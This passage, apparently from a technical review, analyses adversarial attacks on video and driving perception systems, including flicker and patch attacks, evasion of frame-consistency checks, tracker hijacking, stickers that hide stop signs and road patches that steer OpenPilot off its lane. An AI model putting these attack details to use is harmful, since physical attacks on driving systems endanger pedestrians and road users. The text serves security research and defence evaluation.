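Here, shift moves the last o frames of the perturbation to the front. The method is EOT with shifts in time as the transformations. A second term kept the labels of other activities correct to avoid attracting attention. The attack altered every frame, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, and the classifier mislabelled over 80% of clips showing the targeted activity. On some videos, one still pattern repeated on every frame was enough, so the perturbation didn't need to be aligned with the video. The attacker needs white-box knowledge and a way to alter the video feed, such as malware.

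A flicker attack adds the same colour shift to every pixel in a frame and varies the shift from frame to frame. The shift has no spatial pattern, and each frame looks like the original scene in slightly different light, so a detector that examines single images has little to detect. A check between frames could detect the flicker, but it would also have to tolerate ordinary lighting changes from clouds, headlights and tunnels.

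### Rebuilding a frame from its neighbours

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, proposed the best-known check between frames. It relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture has moved from one frame to another. The check has five steps:

1. Estimate the flow from an earlier frame to the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow, then move the earlier frame's pixels along it. The result is a pseudo-frame, a prediction of the current frame made from older pixels.
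3. Do the same with other earlier frames, up to five in the tests.
4. Run the model on the current frame and on each pseudo-frame.
5. Raise an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

On ordinary video, the current frame and the pseudo-frames look similar, so the model gives similar outputs. A perturbation tuned to the current frame's exact pixels will be missing from the pseudo-frames or out of place in them, so the outputs differ.

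The team tested AdvIT on models that label every pixel, estimate human poses or detect objects. Against attacks that perturbed each frame independently, the AUC was between 97% and 100%. For strong attacks on object detectors, which could change pixel values by 32 steps out of 255, the AUC fell to 83.5% with one earlier frame and 95.2% with five. The check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, so only the fastest version could keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second.

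The measure for object detection has gaps that these tests did not cover. For each box that the detector draws in the pseudo-frame, AdvIT finds the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, then averages the overlaps to get a score. It ignores the boxes' labels, so an attack that changes "stop sign" to "speed limit" without moving the box would leave the score unchanged. A false object that appears only in the current frame would also leave it unchanged, because the comparison starts from the boxes in the pseudo-frame. As with Chen and colleagues' consistency score, hiding one pedestrian on a busy street changes the average only slightly.

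Xiao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, and Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed almost the same. The attacker looks for a change E to the current frame X that brings the model g close to a chosen wrong output y, both on that frame and on the pseudo-frames. With X′ as an earlier frame and α as the random noise, the attacker minimises

loss(g(X + E), y) + the sum over earlier frames X′ of loss(g(warp(X′, flow(X′, X + E) + α)), y)

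The attack uses EOT, averaging over 30 draws of the noise. But E changes only the current frame, while the pixels of each pseudo-frame come from X′, so the attacker can affect a pseudo-frame only by distorting the flow, which just rearranges those pixels. Someone who controls the video feed could optimise the changes to all the frames together, as Wei and colleagues did for clips. The perturbation in the earlier frames would then carry over into the pseudo-frames. The reported result does not cover this stronger attack.

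A later test shows that the check's success depends heavily on the attack. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested AdvIT on action classifiers against three newer attack methods, some of which keep the perturbation smooth over time, for instance by changing the style of the whole video. AdvIT detected only 9% to 31% of the attacked videos and raised false alarms on 3% to 4% of clean ones. Part of the drop may be due to the alarm threshold, which does not affect the AUC figures. None of the three methods was designed specifically to defeat AdvIT.

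Simpler checks also need clean neighbouring frames. The detector in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) labels each frame and, as *PAT* describes it, treats a frame as adversarial if its label differs from those of adjacent frames. The defence then rebuilds the suspect frame from clean ones nearby. This suits an attack that alters one frame in 40. If every frame has the same wrong label, the detector finds no disagreement and the defence has no clean frame to copy from. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes that the defence's designers tested it only against attackers without access to the model's internals.

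Attackers can also target the flow estimate. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) argues that video models fail partly because attacks corrupt the motion they estimate. Its defence adjusts that motion until applying it to one frame reproduces the next. But *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) had already shown that an attacker can calculate gradients through a neural flow estimator, and that the resulting videos also fool classifiers that use older flow algorithms. Xiao and colleagues found such transfer difficult when the aim was to evade AdvIT. These results are compatible because corrupting the flow enough to confuse a classifier is easier than making it produce a particular pseudo-frame. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022) describes an attack that corrupts the flow of one chosen object while preserving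 the flow of the others, which helps to hide the attack.

### Why a printed patch can pass the check

A patch stuck to the back of a lorry moves with the lorry, and its colours stay nearly constant from one frame to the next, as flow estimators assume for any surface. AdvIT would therefore estimate the patch's motion correctly and put the patch in the right place in the pseudo-frame. If the patch hides the lorry from the model in the current frame, it will probably do so in the pseudo-frame too, in which case the outputs agree and the frame passes the check.

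The random noise in the flow makes little difference, because an attacker who uses EOT has optimised the patch to work despite small shifts and distortions. A stronger attack is no easier to detect, since a patch that works in every frame produces the most consistent wrong output. The check can still detect a patch when it starts or stops working, or when something passes in front of it.

Attackers with access to the video file can imitate this behaviour. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) describes a tool that protects people from deepfakes by adding perturbations that disrupt face detection. To save computation, the tool calculates a perturbation for one frame and carries it to neighbouring frames along the optical flow, much as if it were printed on the face. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) alters clips with a video-generating model. Its clips scored best for smooth motion and low flicker among the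 attacks compared in the paper. Both methods remove much of the inconsistency that AdvIT detects, although neither was built to evade it.

### Cleaning the video before classifying it

Purification is meant to remove a perturbation without first checking whether there is one. In SecVid, a purifier built by Song and colleagues, a neural network converts each frame into a larger set of numbers, most of them close to zero. SecVid then replaces groups of these numbers with the nearest of 1,024 standard values, a coarse rounding meant to destroy fine differences, and a second network rebuilds the frame. Adding a training penalty for frames that do not follow smoothly from one another improved the results by 3% to 9%. Once trained, SecVid processes each frame separately.

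The team attacked two video classifiers on two collections of short action clips, producing 3,911 adversarial videos, all from clips that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. With SecVid, the classifiers labelled 79% to 100% of the attacked videos correctly, depending on the attack, classifier and collection. With DiffPure, which cleans each frame using an image-generating model, they labelled 54% to 71% correctly. SecVid lowered accuracy on unattacked videos by 2 to 5 percentage points. It made classification 1.7 to 4.4 times slower, while DiffPure made it over 40 times slower.

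All the attacks in this comparison were black-box and targeted the classifier without SecVid. Song and colleagues explain that code for some white-box attacks was not available, and argue that SecVid should resist those equally well. In tests on one classifier, raising the perturbation limit from 8 to 64 steps out of 255 reduced accuracy from 84% to 78% for one attack and did not change it for the other two. An attack optimised against SecVid should gain much more from an eightfold increase, which suggests that these attacks were poorly suited to defeating it.

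The SecVid paper's "adaptive" test covered 5% of each frame with a square of random noise to disrupt SecVid's first step. The classifiers still labelled 72% to 89% of the videos correctly, but the noise had not been optimised as an attack. A white-box attacker would optimise the perturbation through both of SecVid's networks and use an approximate gradient for the rounding step, as attackers have done against other image-cleaning defences. SecVid has not been tested against such an attack, so its figures measure protection against attackers who are unaware of the defence.

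### Video foundation models and driving models

Many newer systems are built on a video foundation model, a large network trained on general video that developers adapt to their own tasks. Some of these models are public. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses only the public model, without knowing the task or training data of the system built on it and without sending that system any queries. The attack changes a video so that the public model's internal description of it is far from its description of the original. It also disrupts how that description changes from frame to frame. The attack was effective across 24 tasks, including finding when an action starts and ends and answering questions about a video. Keeping the finished system secret may therefore give little protection if its main component is public.

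*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) tries a similar approach on vision-language models, which describe what a camera records or answer questions about it. The attack first perturbs important objects in selected frames, then perturbs moving regions to make consecutive frames less alike to an open video model, so it does not keep the video coherent as its name suggests. The table gives the success rate per video on two collections of driving footage. Dolphins is specialised for driving, and the other models are general-purpose.

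| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

These rates are hard to interpret because an attack counted as successful if the model's descriptions before and after it shared less than half of their words. "The car slows for a red light" and "The vehicle brakes at a stop signal" share two of 12 different words, so this harmless rewording would count as a successful attack. The second stage also made the videos look less like the originals, lowering their similarity score on BDD100K from 0.93 to 0.82, so some of the improvement may come from a larger perturbation and not from targeting motion. The second stage gave no improvement on Dolphins with BDD100K.

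*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) had earlier used the same principle, fooling video classifiers by making the features of consecutive frames dissimilar. Such attacks conflict with those that evade AdvIT, because disrupting the relation between frames may confuse a video model but also gives a consistency check more inconsistency to detect. An attacker facing both a video model and a consistency check would have to compromise between fooling the model and evading the check, or use a pattern that stays still and causes an error in every frame.

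### How long a patch keeps working

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such errors last. The team put patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in a driving simulator, and tested Dolphins and two other vision-language driving models, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The bus-shelter patch was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the billboard patch to make it steer into a barrier. The attacker could query the models but had no access to their weights. The team optimised the patches with EOT and recorded 8 to 12 outputs on each approach, half a second apart.

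The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the patch. The longest unbroken run of unsafe outputs averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or roughly three to four seconds. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that temporal filtering is ineffective, because a filter that waits for three to five matching outputs would accept an error that lasts six to eight frames.

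They did not run a filter, but their measurements come close to testing that rule. Dolphins gave at least five unsafe outputs in a row in 80% of trials, and LeapVAD did so in all of them. A short filter would fail even if the errors were independent. If each of ten frames had a 76% chance of an unsafe output, three in a row would occur in about 92% of approaches and five in a row in 56%, and the longest run would average 5.2 frames. The measured runs are somewhat longer, so the errors did cluster, but the high rate of unsafe outputs per frame explains most of the runs' length.

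The inference does not extend to every defence that uses multiple frames. At the crossing, the models' output still mentioned a pedestrian in 21% to 48% of frames with the patch present, compared with 90% to 95% without it. A car that braked after any single mention might have stopped in many of the runs, although it would also brake unnecessarily more often. The timing of the mentions matters because the attack was strong between 10 and 25 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake, but failed beyond 30 metres and within 5 metres. The experiment did not test another defence, a tracker that kept a record of a pedestrian detected before the patch took effect.

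Errors lasted longest in LeapVAD, which draws on a memory of earlier cases, at 7.1 to 7.8 frames. In OmniDrive, which processes each frame independently, they lasted 6.2 to 6.9 frames. The difference of about one frame is smaller than the variation between trials, so it is weak evidence that memory prolongs errors, but it is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that longer memory helps errors to spread.

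### When another frame is new evidence

At a point tracked on a moving object, the perturbation in frame t can be written as c + r(t), where c is constant and r(t) varies from frame to frame. Averaging n aligned frames leaves c unchanged. If the varying parts are independent and have mean zero, averaging reduces their typical size by a factor of √n, so nine frames reduce it to a third.

In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern with the roles reversed. They add perturbations to people's videos to stop others from using them to generate fakes, and the adversary tries to remove the perturbations. When they optimised each frame separately, video compression, averaging frames and inserting new frames between existing ones all weakened the protection. A perturbation tuned to one 25-frame video largely stopped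 working when they cut the video to its last nine frames. They then optimised a repeating perturbation over short windows from many videos, made it consistent over time, and included simulated removal attempts. The new version withstood several removal methods not used in the optimisation. Purification over time can therefore work well against frame-by-frame attacks, but much less well against attacks designed to withstand it.

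Even without an attacker who plans ahead, frames can be too alike for averaging them to help much. If the errors in n frames have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging the frames reduces random error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent frames would. Ten frames are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, and to about 1.1 at 0.9.

A printed patch's effect is nearly all constant from frame to frame, and only a change in viewing conditions can make it vary. Distance travelled is therefore a better guide than the number of frames to how much a check between frames can gain. A car moving at 30 km/h covers 28 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second. If the patch is 25 metres away, it looks only about 1% larger in the next frame. Half a second later, the car is 4.2 metres closer and the patch looks 20% larger, yet the patches in Fernandez and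 colleagues' simulations usually still worked after several such steps. If the camera and patch are both stationary, waiting adds almost nothing unless the light changes or something moves in front of the patch.

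## How trackers and memory combine detections over time

The patches in Fernandez and colleagues' simulations failed beyond 30 metres, so a car would often have detected the pedestrian before the patch took effect. That early detection helps only if the system still uses it a few seconds later. Driving systems therefore pass their detections to a tracker, which links the boxes around the same object in successive frames into a track with a position and velocity. Some cars also store a recognised traffic sign until they pass it.

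### How a tracker confirms and drops an object

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, describe the most common design. For each new frame, the tracker goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now from the object's last position and velocity.
2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes and pairs those that overlap best.
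3. It moves each track part of the way towards its matching detection and adjusts the velocity. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, determines how far.
4. It starts a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes a track after R frames in a row without a match.

One recommendation is to set H to 0.2 seconds and R to 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames for a camera recording 30 frames a second. If a patch hides a tracked car for one second, the tracker keeps predicting the car's position for 30 frames and picks it up again when the detector does. To remove the track, the attacker must hide the car for 60 frames in a row, because a single matching detection resets the count.

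Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides objects needs a success rate of over 98% per frame (59 out of 60), which no published attack had reached. This figure is only a rough guide, because the result also depends on how the failures are distributed. If they are independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate succeeds in all 60 frames of a given run only 36% of the time. But a car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 17 metres in 60 frames, so a patch that worked in every frame between 30 and 10 metres, and nowhere else, would delete the track with a success rate of only 40% over a 50-metre approach.

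The tracker also can't preserve an object that it never confirmed. Suppose a patch works from the moment the object comes into range and leaves it detectable in a random 25% of frames. The chance that the detector finds it in any given six consecutive frames is about 0.02%, so the tracker will probably never start a track, however large R is. Raising H makes this hiding easier, while lowering it makes appearing attacks easier.

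### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues found a much quicker attack that exploits the tracker's error correction. It removes the real box from the detector's output and adds a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, so the tracker estimates that the object has started to move sideways.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can take more than one frame. Suppose the car ahead is 2 metres wide and isn't moving sideways. The tracker accepts a match if the area shared by two boxes is at least 30% of the total area they cover. The attacker can then place the false box 1 metre to the side, which leaves an overlap of 33%. After each match, the tracker moves the track 40% of the way to the matched box and adds 20% of the gap between them to the track's velocity, measured in metres per frame.

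After one attacked frame, the track is 0.4 metres to the side and moving at 0.2 metres per frame, so the tracker predicts the car will be at 0.6 metres in the next frame. The real car still overlaps that prediction by 54%, so the tracker recovers if the attack stops here. If the attacker adds another false box 1 metre beyond the prediction, the next predicted position is 1.4 metres. The real car overlaps that prediction by only 18%, so when the detector finds it again, the tracker treats it as a new object. The old track keeps drifting for up to R frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it H times.

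The team tested the attack on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100. Hijacking a track took two to three consecutive frames on average. Attacking three frames succeeded in nearly 100% of clips, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections.

The consequences depend on the direction of the false movement. If the attacker moves a parked car's track into the road, the tracker may report an obstacle there for up to two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. If the attacker moves the track of the car in front out of the way, the tracker misses the real car for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers less than 2 metres in that time, so a crash seems unlikely unless the attacker can repeat the attack.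 A longer R makes brief hiding attacks less effective but also makes the tracker keep a hijacked track for longer.

These attacks were digital. An attacker who knew both the detector and the tracker computed a separate patch for each frame of recorded video. The team measured whether the tracker lost the object, not how a car would have reacted. Ma, Wang and colleagues later presented a hijacking attack on a tracking algorithm that real driving systems use. Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out in *F&F Attack* (2023) that attacks on the matching step may have to be designed for a particular tracker. Their own attack makes the detector miss real objects and report false ones.

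Hijacking also exposes a weakness in a defence based on the tracker's memory, proposed in *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020). The defence compares the detections in each frame with those in a slightly altered copy, but counts only inconsistencies that last longer than R, because the tracker is expected to correct shorter ones. A three-frame hijack would therefore be over long before the defence raised an alarm.

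### Trackers that follow appearance

Siamese trackers search each new frame for the area that best matches a stored image of the object, starting from where they last found it. They don't depend on an estimate of velocity. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) introduces AttrackZone, which projects patterns of light onto nearby roads, walls and vehicles to draw these trackers away from the object. The table gives the average success rate per video across three trackers. An attack succeeded if it moved the tracker's box completely off the object's original position or, for attacks meant to move the box inward, into the centre of the picture.

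| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Digital, 15 clips from a standard tracking collection | 95.5% |
| Digital, 15 simulated street scenes | 91.1% |
| Projector, patterns prepared in advance | 89% |
| Projector, patterns computed during the attack | 80.8% |

The attacks typically took 10 to 100 frames (0.3 to 3 seconds), much longer than the hijacks in Jia and colleagues' tests. Adding a Kalman filter would not have helped much, because Muller and colleagues ran each pattern's effect through one and discarded the pattern if the filtered box overlapped the hijacked box by less than 70%. An attacker can also divide a large movement into small steps to keep the false velocity plausible.

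The projector tests were small, with 5 to 11 live attacks for each tracker used to compute the patterns. The team ran the street tests at night, and in successful physical attacks the patterns covered about 62% of the camera's image. Daylight would require a much stronger projector. The team also found that a lidar still located the object correctly, so a system that gives enough weight to the lidar could detect the conflict.

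Tracking can make an attack more dangerous even if the attacker doesn't hijack a real object's track. In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues describe how intermittent false detections can become a continuous track, which the driving software uses to predict the object's motion. Modern sensors make it difficult to fake a lidar object within 5 metres of a car. But if an attacker fakes a moving object further away, the car may brake hard because its software predicts that the object will cross its path.

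### Cars that remember traffic signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found a much longer memory in commercial cars. They tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they label C1 to C4 without revealing which is which. They used three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, to design stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They optimised each sticker on one of two public detectors, so these were transfer attacks.

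Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with C2 recognising both. These five pairs of car and sign, tested with three methods and two detectors, give 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. It worked every time in the other two, both on C2's stop-sign recognition, one with an RP2 sticker and one with a SIB sticker. The overall success rate was 6.67% per run, whereas the papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%.

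To test the cars' memory, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary trackers typically drop an undetected object within three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

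| Car | Signs recognised | Combinations that hid the sign | Remembered a hidden sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 2 of 12 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so much worse than in the original papers. The table gives little support for that explanation, because C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled does have it. The stickers may have transferred poorly to the cars' unknown models, which would also explain why the attacks failed on C1.

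The slow driving speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph, the limit in the car park, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so each car had about five times as long to recognise the sign as it would on a 25 mph road.

### The arithmetic of repeated looks

Even if memory does not explain the test results, it changes what an attacker has to achieve. If a car remembers a sign after one detection, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign must prevent every detection, but one who wants the car to see a fake sign needs to cause only one. The same is true of a car that brakes on any single detection.

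Suppose a car travels at speed v, can recognise a sign from distance d, and needs time t to memorise it. It covers a distance vt in that time, so it has m = d/(vt) chances. If the attack succeeds at chance j with probability f(j), and the chances are independent, then

hiding success = f(1) × f(2) × … × f(m)

The appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance, so

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

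Experimenters usually measure success over a few fixed stretches of road, not at each chance. With n equal stretches, each contains m/n chances, so the formulas become

hiding success = the product over stretches i of f(i)^(m/n)

appearing success = 1 − the product over stretches i of (1 − f(i))^(m/n)

The table shows the results for a car with five chances and the same success rate at each.

| Success at each chance | Hiding attack succeeds overall | Appearing attack succeeds overall |
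|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77.4% | Almost 100% |

An average success rate can completely obscure this difference. An attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%. A hiding attack with that pattern always fails against a car that remembers signs, while an appearing attack always succeeds.

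Wang and colleagues used the formulas to rescore the three hiding methods in white-box tests, with printed stop signs up to 30 metres away. They measured the share of frames in which each attack succeeded over each of six 5-metre stretches, then calculated the success rate per approach.

| Attack | Worst stretch | Best stretch | Average per frame | Rescored, per approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% | 100% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
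| SIB | 56.6% | 100% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The rescored figures are averages over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second, so they combine cars that have about 54 chances to recognise the sign with cars that have only about two.

Rescoring also reversed the ranking of two SIB attacks. In white-box tests, the appearing attack fooled the detector in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack. But its calculated success rate per approach was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding attack's 45.1%.

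The formulas don't cover attacks that make one sign look like another. Such an attack must work from far away if the car keeps its first reading. If later readings replace earlier ones, it must work close up, because the car uses its last reading before a speed limit sign. The team did not test which rule the cars follow.

### When the looks are not independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that results at different distances are independent. But the sticker, the recognition model and often the light stay the same throughout an approach, so the results may be correlated. If the results at all five distances always agreed, a 50% success rate at each distance would give both hiding and appearing attacks a 50% success rate per approach. In that case, the multiplied estimates would be too low for hiding attacks (3.1%) and too high for appearing attacks (96.9%).

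The road tests show strong dependence between runs. The six successes in 90 runs filled exactly two combinations of three runs each, which would have about a one in 1.4 million chance of happening if successes were scattered at random. Two stickers always worked on one car's stop-sign recognition and all the other combinations always failed, so the 6.67% average does not describe a typical sticker. C2 also keeps detected signs in memory, so each successful sticker presumably hid the stop sign throughout three slow approaches. That would be very unlikely if success at each distance were independent and only as probable as the moderate rates the original papers reported.

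FTE's results by distance also do not fit the opposite extreme, in which all frames in an approach succeed or fail together. It succeeded in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. An attack that reliably fails at some point in the approach will fail against a car with memory, whether or not its other results are correlated. Independence matters most for middling success rates such as 50%, which a sticker could reach by working on about half the frames in every approach or on all the frames in half the approaches.

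If the results were as dependent as these rates allow, hiding would succeed at the rate of its worst stretch and appearing at the rate of its best. For SIB, this raises the hiding figure modestly, from 45.1% to 56.6%. For FTE, it gives 3.1%, which is lower than the rescored 5.2% because a car that needs a full second to memorise a sign covers two or three of the 5-metre stretches in that time, and the calculation averages the weak stretch with its neighbours. Under any degree of dependence, hiding can never be easier than appearing at equal rates, because succeeding every time cannot be more likely than succeeding at least once.

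The formulas also use the share of frames in which the attack succeeds as the probability that it succeeds for a whole chance. This assumption is less obvious but may matter more. Suppose a chance lasts 20 frames and the attack hides the sign in a random half of them. A car that memorises a sign after one detection will almost certainly remember this one, but a car that needs 20 detections in a row almost certainly won't. The formula gives the attack a 50% probability of success against either car. The parked-car experiment shows that one second of viewing is enough, but not how many detections the cars need within that second.

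### Whether the car stops in time

In the rescored rates, a hiding attack also fails if the car recognises the stop sign at any point before passing it. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so a detection at 8 metres comes too late. Beyond 15 metres, SIB hid the sign in 99.2% to 100% of frames. If the car has one chance to detect the sign every 5 metres, and only the chances that leave room to brake are counted, SIB's hiding success is about 99% rather than 45%.

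Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector also keep the car from stopping. They filmed printed stop signs from the roadside at 4 to 45 metres and recorded how often each detector found them. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and brakes. In each frame, the simulation randomly kept or dropped the sign's detection according to the measured rate. The published attacks had average success rates of up to 71.2% per frame, but none made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

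That 71.2% greatly exaggerates the attack's effect. It is the average success rate for RP2 against YOLOv2, an old detector that never found even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and it counts all those distant frames as successes. Within 20 metres, the rate was about 35%, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. SIB failed against YOLOv3 because the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had confirmed it before the car reached its braking distance.

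The team then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they sampled sign sizes as often as an approaching car would see them, whereas earlier methods had sampled sizes uniformly when optimising for different distances. A sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed sees sizes with a frequency proportional to 1/s². A car approaching from 40 metres to 10 spends two-thirds of the time beyond 20 metres, but the sizes it sees there make up only a third of the range. Second, the new attacks covered only the stretch from where the detector first finds the sign to where the car must start braking.

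The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line in 10 runs for each setting. With the published versions of the attacks, the car never crossed the line in any of the six settings.

| Redesigned attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

A dash means the car did not reliably stop even for a clean sign. The average increase was about 70 percentage points, compared with 20 for the sampling change alone and 28 for the narrower range alone. The attacks worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to recognise the sign from further away, where it looks smaller.

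A longer memory did not help: the redesigned FTE attack succeeded in about 98% of runs at 35 mph across two braking strengths and three tracker settings, including one that keeps a lost object for 40 frames. Between 20 and 25 metres, YOLOv5 found the sign in only 6.6% of frames. Two of the settings require four detections in a row, and at that detection rate the chance of this in any given four frames is about one in 50,000. The tracker was therefore very unlikely to confirm the sign while the car could still stop.

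The failure of the published attacks was also specific to stop signs. In the same simulator, an existing adversarial T-shirt design made the car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. All these results are for white-box attacks in simulation. The simulation also drops each detection independently, which breaks up long streaks of misses, so it probably underestimates attacks whose successes cluster.

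### When the car's own movement changes the next view

In the stop-sign tests, the car's speed affected when it detected the sign, but the attacker did not steer the car. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied a more complex closed loop, a lane-centring system that finds the lane markings and steers to stay between them. The adversarial patch looks like a dirty road repair and makes the system detect a lane that bends to one side.

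Fooling this system for a single frame has almost no effect. The steering can turn by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car about 0.3 millimetres sideways. The attack must therefore keep working as the car drifts, even though the drift changes the camera's view of both the patch and the lane. The system would correct an ordinary steering error, because the next frame would show the car off-centre.

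Sato and colleagues included this feedback in the optimisation. With P as the patch, each simulated step has three parts:

view(t) = what the camera sees from position(t) with P on the road

steering(t) = the lane-centring system's response to view(t)

position(t + 1) = where position(t) and steering(t) take the car

They started from a recording of a normal drive and shifted and rotated its frames to match the car's new position at each step. They then adjusted the patch P to bend the perceived lane as much as possible over the whole sequence, and repeated the process with the new patch. EOT would instead draw positions at random from a chosen range, regardless of where the attack sends the car.

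The target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in many cars. The team tested 40 recorded clips, attacking each one once to the left and once to the right. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. Depending on how inconspicuous the patch had to be, 97.5% to 100% of attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

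They also compared their method with single-frame EOT, using the same lane-bending objective and keeping the best result from several frames. The table lists success rates by scenario.

| Length of patch | Planned for the car's drift | EOT on a single frame |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66% | 0% |
| 18 metres | 83% | 9% |
| 24 metres | 91% | 21% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 50% |

The successful method not only planned for the drift but also optimised for many frames, while the other optimised for one, so a fairer comparison would use EOT over the whole approach. The patch did not depend on an exact prediction of the car's path. It still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the car was on average 1 metre from the planned position. In a driving simulator, from each of 18 starting positions, the car first steered towards the centre of the lane, then drifted left as the patch took effect and hit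 a barrier or an oncoming truck.

The attacker needs the same lane-centring system as the victim, a recording of the road, and a large patch (5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long in the main tests). The team tested a printed patch only on a one-twelfth-scale model road with a stationary camera, where the system's steering angle was within 5% of the planned angle.

A test on a real car fed the attack's simulated lane errors directly into OpenPilot on a Toyota Camry travelling at about 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 trials. Its lane-departure warning did not activate because it relied on the same corrupted lane detection. The automatic emergency braking never activated either, and the collision warning sounded in only five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The other safety features therefore did not catch the error in time, but the trials did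 not test whether a full-sized patch on a real road would cause that error.

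## Checking an object's class against its motion

In the Toyota trials, the lane-departure warning failed because it relied on the same corrupted lane detection as the steering. A useful check needs evidence unaffected by the attack, and an object's motion may provide it. If a detector labels the car ahead a pedestrian, a measured speed of 100 km/h shows that the label is wrong. Driving systems usually work out an object's class and path separately and never compare them. A trajectory–appearance check compares them and raises an alarm when they don't fit. How well it works depends largely on whether the attacker can alter the measured motion as easily as the label.

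### Recognising an object by its track

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, introduced PercepGuard to catch attacks that make a detector mislabel a real object. PercepGuard's input contains no pixels. For each frame i, it takes the tracker's box b(i), described by the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent network combines each new box with its memory g of the earlier ones:

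g(i) = R(b(i), g(i − 1))

A final layer turns the latest memory into a score for each class. If the highest-scoring class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

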